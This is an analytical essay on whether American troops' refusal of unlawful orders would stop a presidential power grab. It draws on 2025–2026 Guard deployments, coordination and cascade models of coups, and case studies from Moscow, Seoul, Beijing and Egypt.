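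Esper and Milley stopped Trump from ordering the active-duty units in, so neither had an order to refuse. This may be more effective than refusing an order afterwards, because no junior officer has to risk a court-martial. But it worked only because Trump listened and because those two men held those jobs. They were also not resolute from the start. On the evening of 1 June, both walked with Trump across Lafayette Square shortly after police cleared protesters from the area, and Milley later apologised for being there.

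In December 2020, after Trump lost the election, his former national security adviser Michael Flynn suggested in a television interview that the president could use the military to rerun the vote in states he had lost. The Army's civilian head and its top general responded publicly that the military had no role in determining the outcome of an election. Trump did not order this.

### Los Angeles and Washington

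In June 2025 the administration sent about 4,000 California Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles, with orders to protect federal officers and property. No unit is on record as refusing. Some Guard members objected in interviews, and one told the *New York Times* that the operation's "moral injuries" would last. In July the newspaper reported that at least two commanders who objected to the mission had been reassigned by superiors to unrelated work. Carpenter and Santoso mention a rise in calls to the GI Rights Hotline, which advises service members on their legal options.

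The deployment tested whether troops would refuse an order of doubtful legality, and nearly all of them obeyed. A district judge later ruled that some of what they did was illegal, but troops guarding a federal building in June could not easily have known that. Their refusal also would not have prevented a seizure of power, since they faced protesters, not legislators or election officials. The two commanders' objections are still informative because their superiors evidently preferred reassigning them to putting them on trial, which avoided a public confrontation and let the mission continue without them.

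The administration's Washington deployment has lasted much longer. Trump declared a crime emergency in August 2025 and at first mobilised about 800 members of the city's Guard. On 26 November 2025, a gunman shot two Guard members from West Virginia near the White House, killing one, and Hegseth sent 500 more troops in response. According to Glenn's *Pete Hegseth Expands National Guard's D.C. Deployment*, the force peaked at nearly 5,000 in the summer of 2026.

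On 29 October 2026, five days before the midterm elections, Hegseth authorised the Guard to use boats, Humvees and marked police cars to support police operations. Guard members may not pursue suspects or make arrests, and federal officers must be on the boats to make any arrests. The commander of the brigade that runs the boats said the Guard was adding to police capacity and not replacing the police.

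Each of these steps is small, and a soldier who accepted last year's orders would find it hard to explain why this year's are different. Troops have carried out the mission for more than a year without any reported refusal by a unit. Their compliance is weak evidence of how they would respond to an order to keep members of Congress out of the Capitol, but because of it, thousands of troops are already in the capital, doing work that residents and soldiers have become used to.

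Governors have more room to refuse than soldiers do. In August 2025, Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, declined a request to send Guard troops to Washington. After the midterms, *Will newly-elected Democratic governors recall their National Guard troops from D.C.?* (Lonsdorf, 2026) counted five states with troops in the city that had replaced Republican governors with Democrats. *Newly elected Democratic governors could bring troops home* (Dempsey and Jaime, 2026) listed six states, whose 662 troops, 514 of them from Georgia, made up more than a fifth of the roughly 2,950 then in the capital. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, had criticised the mission but hadn't announced a recall by late November, and Iowa's, Rob Sand, wanted to consult military leaders and Guard members first.

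### The boat strikes

The administration defends its strikes on suspected drug boats by arguing that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make the crews lawful targets. No service member has publicly refused to take part, though Senator Slotkin told the *New York Times* that serving troops had contacted her because they worried about their own liability.

Admiral Alvin Holsey, the commander in Latin America who retired early, announced his departure in October 2025, less than a year into a job that usually lasts about three. He gave no public reason, though news reports also described friction with Hegseth. If he left because of the strikes, retiring was a quiet form of refusal. He did not tell the troops below him that he thought anything was wrong, so they had no example to follow.

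The second missile strike on the first boat, which killed two survivors, was the closest test of whether troops would refuse a manifestly unlawful order. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it and had acted within his authority and the law. In *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders*, Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey (2025) note that legal analysts, including several at the publication Lawfare, call the strike clearly unlawful, and they ask why the military agreed to carry it out. If the analysts are right, military refusal failed as a check in a case that the Pentagon's own manual covers.

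That case differs from a domestic power grab. A small group of specialists fired on foreigners far from home after their government had labelled them terrorists, and some of those involved may not have known that anyone had survived the first missile. Soldiers facing a crowd of Americans would see their targets, speak their language and probably have relatives who agreed with the crowd. But the strike weakens the assumption that elite, well-trained professionals will reliably refuse to cross a clear legal line.

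### The 2026 midterm elections

For much of 2026, election officials prepared for the possibility that Trump would send troops or federal agents to the polls. Shortly before the vote, a reporter asked him whether troops should go to polling stations, and he replied that "you have to make sure you have honest elections" (Lonsdorf, *Ex-national security officials work with locals on worst-case scenarios for midterms*). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already said there were no plans to send them (AP, *US military has no plans to send troops to the polls*, 31 August 2026).

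No such order came. myportal.gr's *Εκλογές στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), citing CNN, reported that governors in five states used small numbers of Guard troops under state command, mostly for cybersecurity. Washington State's governor made unarmed, plainclothes Guard members available to watch ballot drop boxes, because someone had set fire to ballots there in 2024. The Justice Department sent monitors to every state but barred immigration and FBI agents from that role, according to Hindustan Times' *ICE and FBI agents stay off polling places for US midterms* (2026).

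The administration fought over the election mainly in court, and mostly lost. The night before the vote, the Supreme Court rejected the administration's attempt to make California set aside thousands of ballots in a search for noncitizen voters (The Korea Times, *US Election Day arrives after surge in early voting*, 2026). On election night, as it became clear Republicans would lose both houses of Congress, Trump told the *New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results (NPR, *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference*, 2026).

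The midterms therefore did not test military refusal. They may have shown deterrence, and the law professor Justin Levitt had made roughly that argument to Lonsdorf before the vote. He was fairly sure that troops wouldn't appear at the polls, partly because so many people had organised against it. Groups of former military lawyers had written guidance to help Guard commanders judge whether orders were legal, and retired officers had advised mayors on how to show that civilian law enforcement was still working, which would weaken the case for invoking the Insurrection Act. But Trump may never have intended to send troops, so their absence from the polls doesn't show that he was deterred.

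### Compliance as weakness or as an untested check

People who think refusal is a weak check can point to a consistent record. Since 2025, troops have patrolled cities over governors' objections, carried out tasks that a judge later found illegal, and killed people at sea on a legal theory that most outside experts reject. The few known objectors moved to other jobs or retired, and the missions continued. On this reading, troops who have obeyed one contested order after another will probably obey the next, especially if it is only slightly worse.

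On the opposite reading, nobody has yet given American troops a plainly unlawful order at home. Under the law, soldiers are supposed to presume that orders are lawful, so troops who would never fire on voters would still be expected to guard a federal building in Los Angeles. After the rulings on Portland and Chicago made the law clear, the administration kept federalised troops off the streets, so no soldier had to choose whether to refuse.

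A forecaster can weigh these readings by asking how likely each event would have been if troops reliably refused plainly unlawful orders, and how likely if they did not. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that troops are reliable in this sense. Reliable troops might still obey a contested deployment 95% of the time, and unreliable troops 99% of the time, so compliance in Los Angeles lowers her estimate only to about 49%. If she thinks reliable troops would have fired the second missile 40% of the time, and unreliable troops 80%, that strike alone lowers her estimate from 50% to 33%. These inputs are illustrative, but most plausible values give the same pattern. The deployments are weak evidence because both kinds of troops would almost always obey, while the missile strike is stronger evidence because reliable troops would have been less likely to fire. She should then move part of the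 way back from 33% towards 50%, since a strike on foreigners at sea is an imperfect guide to conduct at home.

In the surveys, between a third and a half of troops were willing to refuse an atrocity, and service members were divided over an anti-democratic president. Neither a leader nor an opponent could therefore be sure whether troops would obey.

The deployment in Washington may soon provide better evidence. If an incoming governor recalls her troops and the administration tells them to stay, Guard members will have to decide which order to obey. If the appeals court rules that the deployment is unlawful and the president keeps troops there in defiance of a final order, officers will have to choose between obeying the president and obeying the court, a choice they did not face in 2025 or 2026.

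## How separate refusals stop a power grab

Suppose half the commanders around Washington think an order to keep Congress out of the Capitol is unlawful and would rather not carry it out. The president could still succeed, because each commander has to guess what the others will do. A commander who refuses along with most of her colleagues helps stop the attempt, but if she refuses alone, she probably loses her career and someone else carries out the order.

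### Why each officer watches the others

An officer in that position can go wrong in two ways. If she refuses and the president wins, she faces a court-martial or worse. Call that cost *a*. If she obeys and the president loses, she may go to prison as an accomplice. Call that cost *b*. Obeying also troubles her conscience whoever wins, which adds a cost *c*. If she thinks the attempt will fail with probability *p*, obeying costs her p × b + c on average and refusing costs her (1 − p) × a. Refusing is then the better choice for her when

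p > (a − c) / (a + b)

Let a and b both be 10. An officer with no scruples (c = 0) refuses if she thinks the attempt will probably fail. An officer with some scruples (c = 4) refuses if she thinks the chance of failure is above 30%. An officer who cares as much about her scruples as about the punishment (c = 10) refuses even if she is nearly sure that the president will succeed.

Nobody does this calculation in a crisis, but it helps explain why armies can change sides abruptly. An officer's estimate of who will win can change in minutes, even though her conscience and the penalties she faces hardly change in a single night. When that estimate shifts, officers with moderate scruples may all change their minds at about the same time.

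Naunihal Singh built his theory of coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), on this dependence, and Davidson's picture of soldiers who mostly want to end up on the winning side comes from him. According to a review in Lawfare, Singh compares three models of a coup: a battle, which the stronger force wins; an election, in which officers back the side they prefer; and a coordination game, in which each person does best by choosing what the others choose. Singh favours the third. Drivers deciding which side of the road to use are in a coordination game, and their personal preference for left or right hardly matters.

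On this account, the plotters' main task is to persuade officers that the outcome is already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to Australian Outlook, successful plotters in his theory bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. This is why plotters target broadcasters. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that a coup has to appear inevitable, and the programme used Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 as its example of how not to do it. The plotters made a state television newsreader announce that the army had taken over, but President Erdoğan soon appeared on a private channel, by video call on a presenter's phone, and urged people into the streets.

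When plotters phone ten commanders privately, each commander learns what the plotters want her to believe, but not what the other nine have heard. If all ten watch the same broadcast, each also knows that the others have seen it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Singh's argument relies heavily on this idea, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* points out.

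Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. Generals can call meetings, find out what other units intend and claim to speak for the whole army, whereas a captain has only his company and surprise. A president attempting a self-coup has even more of these advantages. He can address the nation whenever he likes, and officers expect one another to obey him because they do so every day.

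His theory is about attempts to overthrow a leader, and his data cover 1950 to 2000, so applying it to American officers who refuse a president's order is an inference. The safest part to apply seems to be that officers in a crisis act partly on what they expect other officers to do, since that doesn't depend on the country.

### Ten commanders

In a refusal cascade, each refusal makes the next one more likely. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this logic in 1978 using the example of a crowd deciding whether to riot, and it also applies to commanders.

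Imagine ten commanders who all receive the same unlawful order. The first will refuse no matter what anyone else does. The second will refuse once one other commander has refused, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who will refuse only once the other nine have. The first commander refuses, so the second does too. The third has now seen two refusals and also refuses, and this continues until all ten have refused.

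Now suppose that the president transfers the first commander before giving the order and appoints someone who will refuse only after seeing one other refusal. Every commander is now waiting for someone else to refuse first, so all ten obey. The average number of refusals a commander needs to see has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey of the ten would find almost no difference between the group that stops the president and the group that obeys him.

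Changing a different commander by the same amount has a quite different effect:

| Change to the group | Average number of refusals needed | Commanders who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.5 | 10 |
| The one who needs 0 now needs 1 | 4.6 | 0 |
| The one who needs 5 now needs 6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| The one who needs 9 now needs 10 | 4.6 | 9 |

A second commander willing to refuse alone would make the group much harder to break, because the president would have to find and replace both commanders. The surveys of American troops measure roughly how many would refuse, but not whether a few of them would refuse alone or whether those few hold commands.

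Commanders can only react to refusals they know about. If the first commander refuses in private and the president's staff keep it secret, or if the commander quietly delays instead of refusing, no cascade follows.

Cascades also take time. If news of each refusal takes 20 minutes to reach the next commander, the tenth refuses three hours after the first. A president whose troops need only one hour to clear a building would face four refusals in that time, and whether four are enough to stop the operation depends on which units those commanders lead.

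The example is much simpler than a real crisis, where a famous general's refusal counts for more than an obscure colonel's, and officers also watch crowds, courts and politicians. Tyson and Smith (2016), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model part of this with a group of opponents who can attack a regime and a group of supporters who can defend it. Each group has to coordinate among its own members, and its success also depends on how well the other group coordinates. So a large crowd outside a parliament may persuade officers that the leader will lose, and signs of doubt among the officers may bring out a larger crowd.

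### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991 senior Soviet officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken over. In fact they were holding him at his holiday house in Crimea. The committee, which included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent tanks into Moscow. Although this was a coup against a president, officers received their orders through the normal chain of command, as they would in a self-coup.

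The committee failed to arrest its main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic that June. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and declared the committee's orders illegal. State television showed some of this on the evening news. At the committee's press conference, the acting president's hands visibly shook. By that night any officer with a television could see that the committee didn't control events, and could assume that other officers had seen it too.

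The committee planned to storm the parliament building on the night of 20 August, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, refused. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne forces, held his troops back while keeping in touch with Yeltsin's side, and the head of the air force pressed for the troops to leave the city. The next day the defence minister ordered them out, and the coup collapsed.

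Without those refusals the committee would probably have taken the building. But the Alpha officers refused after two days in which the committee had appeared hesitant on television and tens of thousands of civilians had gathered in the way of an assault. Yeltsin could also claim a democratic mandate that the committee lacked.

Two years later some of the same officers faced a similar order and obeyed. In September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament, which he had no constitutional power to do, and his opponents occupied the same building. After armed supporters of the parliament attacked the television centre, Yeltsin told the army to take the building. Grachev, by then defence minister, reportedly asked for a written order. Yeltsin signed one, and tanks shelled the building on 4 October. This time the man giving the order looked likely to win, and his opponents had already used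 force, which gave the order a justification.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly asks him to. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, lawmakers and soldiers both headed for the National Assembly building. The table combines times from Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025) and ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* with the special prosecutor's account of one colonel's orders, which Segye Ilbo and Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in August 2026.

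| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:46 p.m. | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses the first request to fly troop helicopters through Seoul's airspace |
| 11:10 p.m. | The first troops of the Capital Defense Command leave for the Assembly |
| 11:28 p.m. | The military announces a ban on political activity |
| 11:40 p.m. | The helicopters arrive |
| 12:43 a.m. | Colonel Cho Sung-hyun receives an order to pull lawmakers out |
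| 1:02 a.m. | The Assembly votes to end martial law |
| 1:04 a.m. | Cho tells an officer at the Seogang Bridge that the mission is to drag out everyone inside |
| About 1:24 a.m. | Cho tells him to wait and not to enter |

Kim denied the helicopters clearance three times because the crews wouldn't clearly explain the purpose of the flight. Won estimates that this delayed them by 40 minutes. Kim could do this alone because the helicopters could not cross the city without his approval. He was also asking a routine question that his job entitled him to ask.

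Several other people refused, with no sign that they coordinated. A military lawyer, Yoon Bi-na, and the six others in her office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. Ryu Ga-young, the senior lawyer of the Army's 1st Corps, reported that the martial law orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other corps did. The deputy head of the intelligence service didn't carry out an order to help arrest politicians. At the Assembly, soldiers with loaded weapons moved slowly, avoided violence and fired no shots.

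Refusals were less clear among more senior officers. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, said three days later that he had defied the defence minister's order to drag lawmakers out because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). But he had already sent his troops to the Assembly. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Yoon's lawyers denied the president had ever spoken of dragging anyone out. In September 2026 a court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison and four other commanders to between 10 and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

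Cho's case bears most directly on Singh's theory. For more than a year Koreans knew him as the colonel who told his troops not to cross the bridge. Won praised him, and the defence ministry gave him a medal. In August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in an insurrection, arguing that he had cooperated until the Assembly voted and then changed his mind. An earlier special prosecutor had concluded from the same conduct that Cho dragged his feet, finally refused and helped to end martial law quickly. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, Cho says he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and kept the troops at the bridge to avoid acting. No court has decided between these accounts.

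If the new prosecutor is right, Cho refused only once he saw that Yoon was losing, so his refusal did not help cause Yoon's failure. If the earlier prosecutor is right, Cho was one of the first to refuse, but he did it so quietly that investigators can't agree on when he started.

The prosecutions will also affect whether Korean officers obey next time. The commanders' sentences raise the penalty for obeying (b in the formula), which makes refusal more attractive. But Cho's indictment may discourage officers who have already taken the first steps from turning back, since doing so late may not protect them. A member of the earlier prosecutor's team told Seoul Shinmun that charging soldiers for failing to refuse an unlawful order judges them with hindsight.

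The refusals gave other people time to defeat martial law. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, used a live broadcast from his car to call citizens to the Assembly, then climbed a fence to get in. Crowds gathered, and other lawmakers scaled the walls. All 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon had left the television channels and the internet working, so officers could watch the vote live. He also hadn't secured the support of his own party's leaders. In Asia Times, John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile data on coups, called this very unusual.

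Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and he is appealing a life sentence for insurrection.

### Beijing, 1989

By mid-May 1989 students demanding political reform had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks, and Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, had decided to impose martial law. General Xu Qinxian led the 38th Army, an elite force based about 90 miles away. On 18 May commanders summoned him from a hospital, where he was recovering from a kidney stone, and ordered him to send about 15,000 armed troops to the capital to join an initial force of 50,000. He told his superiors that he disagreed, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

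The details come from a six-hour video of Xu's court-martial, which appeared online in November 2025. Historians who examined the video saw no reason to doubt that it is genuine. Xu argued that the students were mixed in with the public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025).

Xu's superiors dismissed him, and a military court sent him to prison in secret. The first troops who tried to enter the city on 20 May couldn't get through the crowds and withdrew. On the night of 3 June, troops forced their way in and shot civilians, killing hundreds at the very least. Xu's own army took part under other officers.

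In the terms of the example, Xu was a commander who would refuse even if no one else did. Seven retired generals shared his doubts and signed a letter that May asking the army to stay out of Beijing, but they no longer commanded any troops. No serving commander of Xu's rank openly joined him. He had refused in a closed meeting and the party controlled the newspapers and television, so officers elsewhere could at most hear rumours. No independent court or legislature could stop the party from punishing a general.

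Deng also had sixteen days between Xu's refusal and the killings, long enough to replace him, bring in armies from other regions and try again. Yoon's opponents had to hold out for less than three hours before the Assembly's vote gave every officer a lawful reason to stop. Xu's refusal may also have delayed the crackdown by some days, but Beijing had no institution that could use the delay.

### Egypt, 2011

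Protests against Hosni Mubarak, who had ruled Egypt for almost thirty years, began on 25 January 2011. The police lost control of the streets within days, and Mubarak sent in the army. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the people and called their demands legitimate. Mubarak resigned on 11 February and handed power to the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a committee of the most senior generals.

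It isn't clear that the army ever refused an order, because Field Marshal Tantawi, the defence minister, later testified that nobody had asked it to fire on protesters. The army's public promise may have made such an order pointless, because Mubarak then knew the army would refuse and the protesters knew they could stay. Strikes were also spreading across the country, the United States was pressing for a transfer of power, and many generals disliked the prospect of Mubarak's son succeeding him.

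Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, attribute the generals' decision to the interests of the army's leaders. Junior officers and conscripts often don't want to shoot peaceful crowds, and an order to do so might split the army. Senior officers have more to lose from a revolution because they hold power and wealth under the existing system. Removing the ruler lets them keep the army together and keep most of that power and wealth.

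Egypt's army declined to use force to save Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and its generals then governed until voters elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood in 2012. In July 2013, after mass protests against Morsi, the army removed him. The next month security forces, including the army, killed hundreds of his supporters in Cairo. General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who had led the takeover, became president in 2014.

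Koehler and Albrecht identified 77 mass uprisings against undemocratic governments between 1945 and 2014. Officers staged coups in 22 of them, and all 22 removed the ruler. Most of the coups were attempts by the army's leadership to preserve the existing system, and instability and illiberal politics usually followed. Officers didn't take power in the other 55 uprisings, so an army that abandons a ruler doesn't always replace him.

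### How often self-coups succeed

Researchers disagree about how many self-coups there have been and how many succeeded. Goldsmith counts 147 between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 incidents that didn't fully meet his criteria. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, count 31 over almost the same period. Chin and Wright count 46 since 1945, including only those by democratically elected leaders.

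| Who attempted the self-coup | Source | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of dictatorships | Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 21 | 18 |
| Presidents in presidential democracies | Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 7 | 2 |
| Leaders in parliamentary democracies | Pion-Berlin and colleagues | 2 | 2 |
| Democratically elected leaders | Chin and Wright | 46 | More than four in five |

For comparison, about half of ordinary coup attempts fail. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, the dataset Pion-Berlin and colleagues started from, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts since 1945.

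The two success rates for democracies, 4 of 9 and more than four in five, differ partly because the sources count different things. Chin and Wright include attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections, and only about a quarter of their cases involve a declared emergency. A leader who jails his main rival before an election may need only a prosecutor and a few police officers. Pion-Berlin and colleagues focus on leaders who coerced or closed a legislature or court, which usually takes soldiers. The numbers of cases are also small. A result of 2 in 7 would not be surprising if the long-run success rate of such attempts by presidents in democracies were anywhere from 4% to 71%.

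The failures are more relevant to military refusal. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe five in democracies, in Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador, Gambia and El Salvador. The army declined to back the president in all but El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele marched into the legislature in 2020 with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. He backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him. The army supported the leaders who succeeded in closing the legislature in Peru, Uruguay and Pakistan.

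The pattern is strong, but the sample is very small and doesn't prove that refusal caused the failures. In Ecuador in 2005, Congress had already voted to remove President Gutiérrez when the army withdrew its support and escorted him from the palace. In Gambia, troops from neighbouring countries forced out President Jammeh. Armies may often abandon a president because he is already losing, as Singh's theory would predict, and a researcher coding the case afterwards would still record a failed self-coup without military support.

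Rich, long-standing democracies barely appear in the data. None of the nine cases that Pion-Berlin and colleagues compare took place in one. Uruguay in 1973 came closest because it had a long democratic tradition, and its army backed the president. South Korea is rich but has been a democracy only since the late 1980s. Chin and Wright say that self-coups typically don't happen in countries like the United States, and the American case on their list is Trump's attempt to overturn his 2020 defeat. A base rate for the United States taken from these success rates therefore relies almost entirely on countries with weaker courts and younger parties.

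### The case for a decisive backstop

The best reason to treat refusal as decisive is still that a leader needs many people to cooperate. If an operation requires five commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all five obey is only 33%. With twenty commanders, it falls to about 1%. Colonel Kim's three refusals in Seoul are a real example of one officer in the right post holding up a national operation.

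Forethought argues that soldiers in mature democracies expect one another to be loyal to democratic institutions. If American officers do, they would start with a high estimate of the chance (p) that a power grab fails, so even officers with modest scruples would refuse. A president would also find it hard to "make a fact" when thousands of news outlets and fifty governors could contradict him on air.

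Recent cases outside the United States fit this view. In Peru in December 2022, President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress. The armed forces and police said publicly that they would not support him, and Congress removed him within hours. In Brazil that month, Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost the presidential election, was exploring ways to stay in power. The heads of the army and air force later testified that they had rejected the idea. In 2025 a court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup, which he denies. It also convicted the head of the navy, whom witnesses accused of offering Bolsonaro his forces. Refusals by two of the three commanders were enough to stop the plan, perhaps because the navy could not have controlled the country alone.

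The calculation about five commanders assumes that they decide independently, but Singh's main argument is that they don't. If the other four copy the first, the chance that all five obey is 80% instead of 33%. Copying can also help the refusers, because if the first commander refuses, so do the other four. Where officers watch one another closely, the result depends mostly on who acts first and who hears about it, and involving more officers offers much less protection than it seems to.

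### What refusal needs from others, and what it can damage

Soldiers did not stop the attempt by themselves in any of the four cases. In Moscow and Seoul, elected politicians gave officers someone else to obey, and crowds made using force riskier. In Beijing, where no elected body could overrule Deng, one general's refusal changed very little. A forecaster who attributes Yoon's defeat entirely to military refusal, and then counts South Korea's legislature as a separate safeguard, would count the legislature's contribution twice.

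American officers might also be less inclined to refuse than their loyalty to the constitution suggests. In an article published by the Belfer Center, Sharan Grewal finds that the armies that help presidents carry out self-coups tend to be weaker and less political than the armies most likely to stage coups of their own. They have less to lose, and they have learned to obey civilians. A Tunisian general told Grewal that calling President Saied's orders unconstitutional would itself have been an intervention in politics. By Grewal's reasoning, the US military's power and funding should make it more likely to refuse, because a president has little to bribe it with, but its very thorough training of officers to defer to civilian leaders should make it less likely to.

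Outside pressure also contributed in several cases. Grewal notes that American pressure reportedly did the most to convince Brazil's generals not to back Bolsonaro. No foreign government has comparable influence over the Pentagon.

Refusal can also split an army. If half the units in a capital obey and the other half try to stop them, they may end up fighting each other, which most officers dread. In Romania in December 1989, the army first fired on protesters and then turned against the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. About 1,100 people died in the revolution, most of them after Ceaușescu had fled, and many in confused shooting in which soldiers mistook other soldiers for enemies. Fear of such fighting may lead officers all to refuse together, or it may lead the doubtful ones to go along with whichever side seems larger.

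An army that refuses successfully may also become the arbiter of politics. The risk is lower in the United States than in Egypt, where generals had ruled or stood behind the ruler for decades. But the American military came close to facing it in January 2021. Six days after the attack on the Capitol, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent all service members a memo saying that the attack was unlawful and that Joe Biden would be inaugurated on 20 January. Pion-Berlin and colleagues treat this as dissent from a president who still disputed the result. By then the courts had rejected Trump's claims and Congress had certified the vote, so the generals were repeating a decision others had made. If the courts and Congress had disagreed about who had won, the same memo would have amounted to the military choosing the president.

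Grewal suggests creating channels through which armies and parliaments can refer doubtful orders to judges, so that officers don't have to decide for themselves whether an order is constitutional. A ruling would also give every commander the same public signal at the same time, which is how a cascade starts. But the judges would have to act within hours, as South Korea's lawmakers did, and officers would still have to refuse or delay the order until then.

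## Replacing the officers and units that might refuse

A president who expects resistance can replace likely refusers months before he gives an unlawful order. In the earlier example, transferring one of the ten commanders was enough. A real president has to guess whom to transfer, and the replacements may be no more obedient.

Under American law, the president can relieve any general or admiral of a post without giving a reason, and most officers who lose a senior post then retire. The Senate has to confirm a permanent successor, but an acting officer can do the job in the meantime.

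### The record since January 2025

President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth began with the most senior posts. The dates and explanations below come mainly from Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026), TRT World's *Here's how Pete Hegseth sent a seismic shock across US military* and Stewart's *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (2026).

| Date | Officer | Post | Public explanation |
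|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | General CQ Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | None |
| 21 February 2025 | Admiral Lisa Franchetti | Head of the Navy | None |
| 21 February 2025 | Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer | Top lawyers of the Army and Air Force | Hegseth thought them not "well suited" |
| 2 April 2026 | General Randy George | Head of the Army | Time for a change of leadership |
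| 28 October 2026 | Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia | Strategy and plans director, Joint Staff | Leaking classified information |

Other senior officers left early without a public dismissal, including the head of the Air Force two years into a four-year term. By September 2026, only two of the service chiefs Hegseth had inherited remained, those of the Marine Corps and Space Force, according to Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (2026). The Army had no Senate-confirmed leader at that point, because its civilian head, Dan Driscoll, had resigned after months of clashes with Hegseth and a general had replaced George in an acting capacity.

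Hegseth has also blocked promotions. Normally a board of senior officers selects candidates, the civilian head of the service certifies them, and the president sends their names to the Senate. In March 2026 NPR confirmed that Hegseth had stopped four Army officers, two of them Black and two women, from becoming one-star generals, according to Michigan Public's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* (2026). He then struck nine Navy officers from a list for promotion to admiral. Three were women, two were Black men and four were white men, according to Washington Examiner's *Hegseth blocks one-star promotions as Pentagon claims evidence of meritocracy* (2026). The Pentagon denies that race or sex played a part. The *New York Times* also found that Hegseth had pressed the Navy to fast-track his military aide, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth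 'Axed Female and Black Admirals'* (2026).

News organisations' totals differ because they count different things:

- CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* gave at least 20 by September 2026. This includes civilian leaders and people who resigned.
- The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Goons Scramble to Trash Fired Top General* gave at least 26 in late October, counting only generals and admirals who had left.
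- The *New York Times* gave more than 80 by early September, nearly 10% of the senior leadership. As Mundo Now's *Hegseth Military Purge?* (2026) points out, this adds blocked promotions to removals.

The *Times* also counted at least 45 officers whom Hegseth struck from promotion lists in 2026. Subtracting 45 from 80 doesn't give a reliable number of dismissals, because the 45 leaves out promotions he blocked in 2025.

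Hegseth claims more dismissals than reporters do. In September 2026 he told troops that "we fired 10 percent" of generals and admirals, which would be about 80 people. He also ordered the services to double an earlier planned cut, to 20% by 1 January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). But Vanguard reports that the number of generals and admirals rose from 831 in May 2025 to 851 in July 2026, so until then he had mostly been replacing senior officers. For military refusal, this matters more than the size of the group, since eliminating a post leaves no one in it to obey an order.

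### Why the officers left

Presidents have always chosen their commanders. Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing his policy in Korea. In Jaffe, Schmitt and Cooper's *Hegseth Is Purging Military Leaders With Little Explanation*, Kori Schake, a defence scholar who served in George W. Bush's White House, accepts that a new administration may pick leaders it trusts, though she thinks the Trump administration is wasting talent. So a dismissal is weak evidence by itself that a president is preparing to give unlawful orders.

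Hegseth calls the removals accountability and says earlier leaders promoted people to meet racial and gender quotas. The Pentagon says it promotes officers for merit and commitment to fighting wars. Adam Wasserman, a retired CIA analyst and one of the critics of the removals, argues in *Let Me Count the Ways* that a compliant leadership makes it easier to invoke the Insurrection Act and send active-duty troops against the president's opponents.

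El Cronista's *The 'Pentagon purge' explained* lists four kinds of reason officials have given reporters for the removals: leak investigations, disagreements with Hegseth, past work on diversity, and ties to General Milley. The Pentagon has confirmed only the leak investigation.

Sylvia's dismissal would be an ordinary one if the accusation is true. The Pentagon says that Air Force investigators investigated him and that it referred the matter to the Justice Department. An unnamed official claimed he had failed three polygraph tests, but by the end of October the Pentagon had published no evidence and nobody had charged him.

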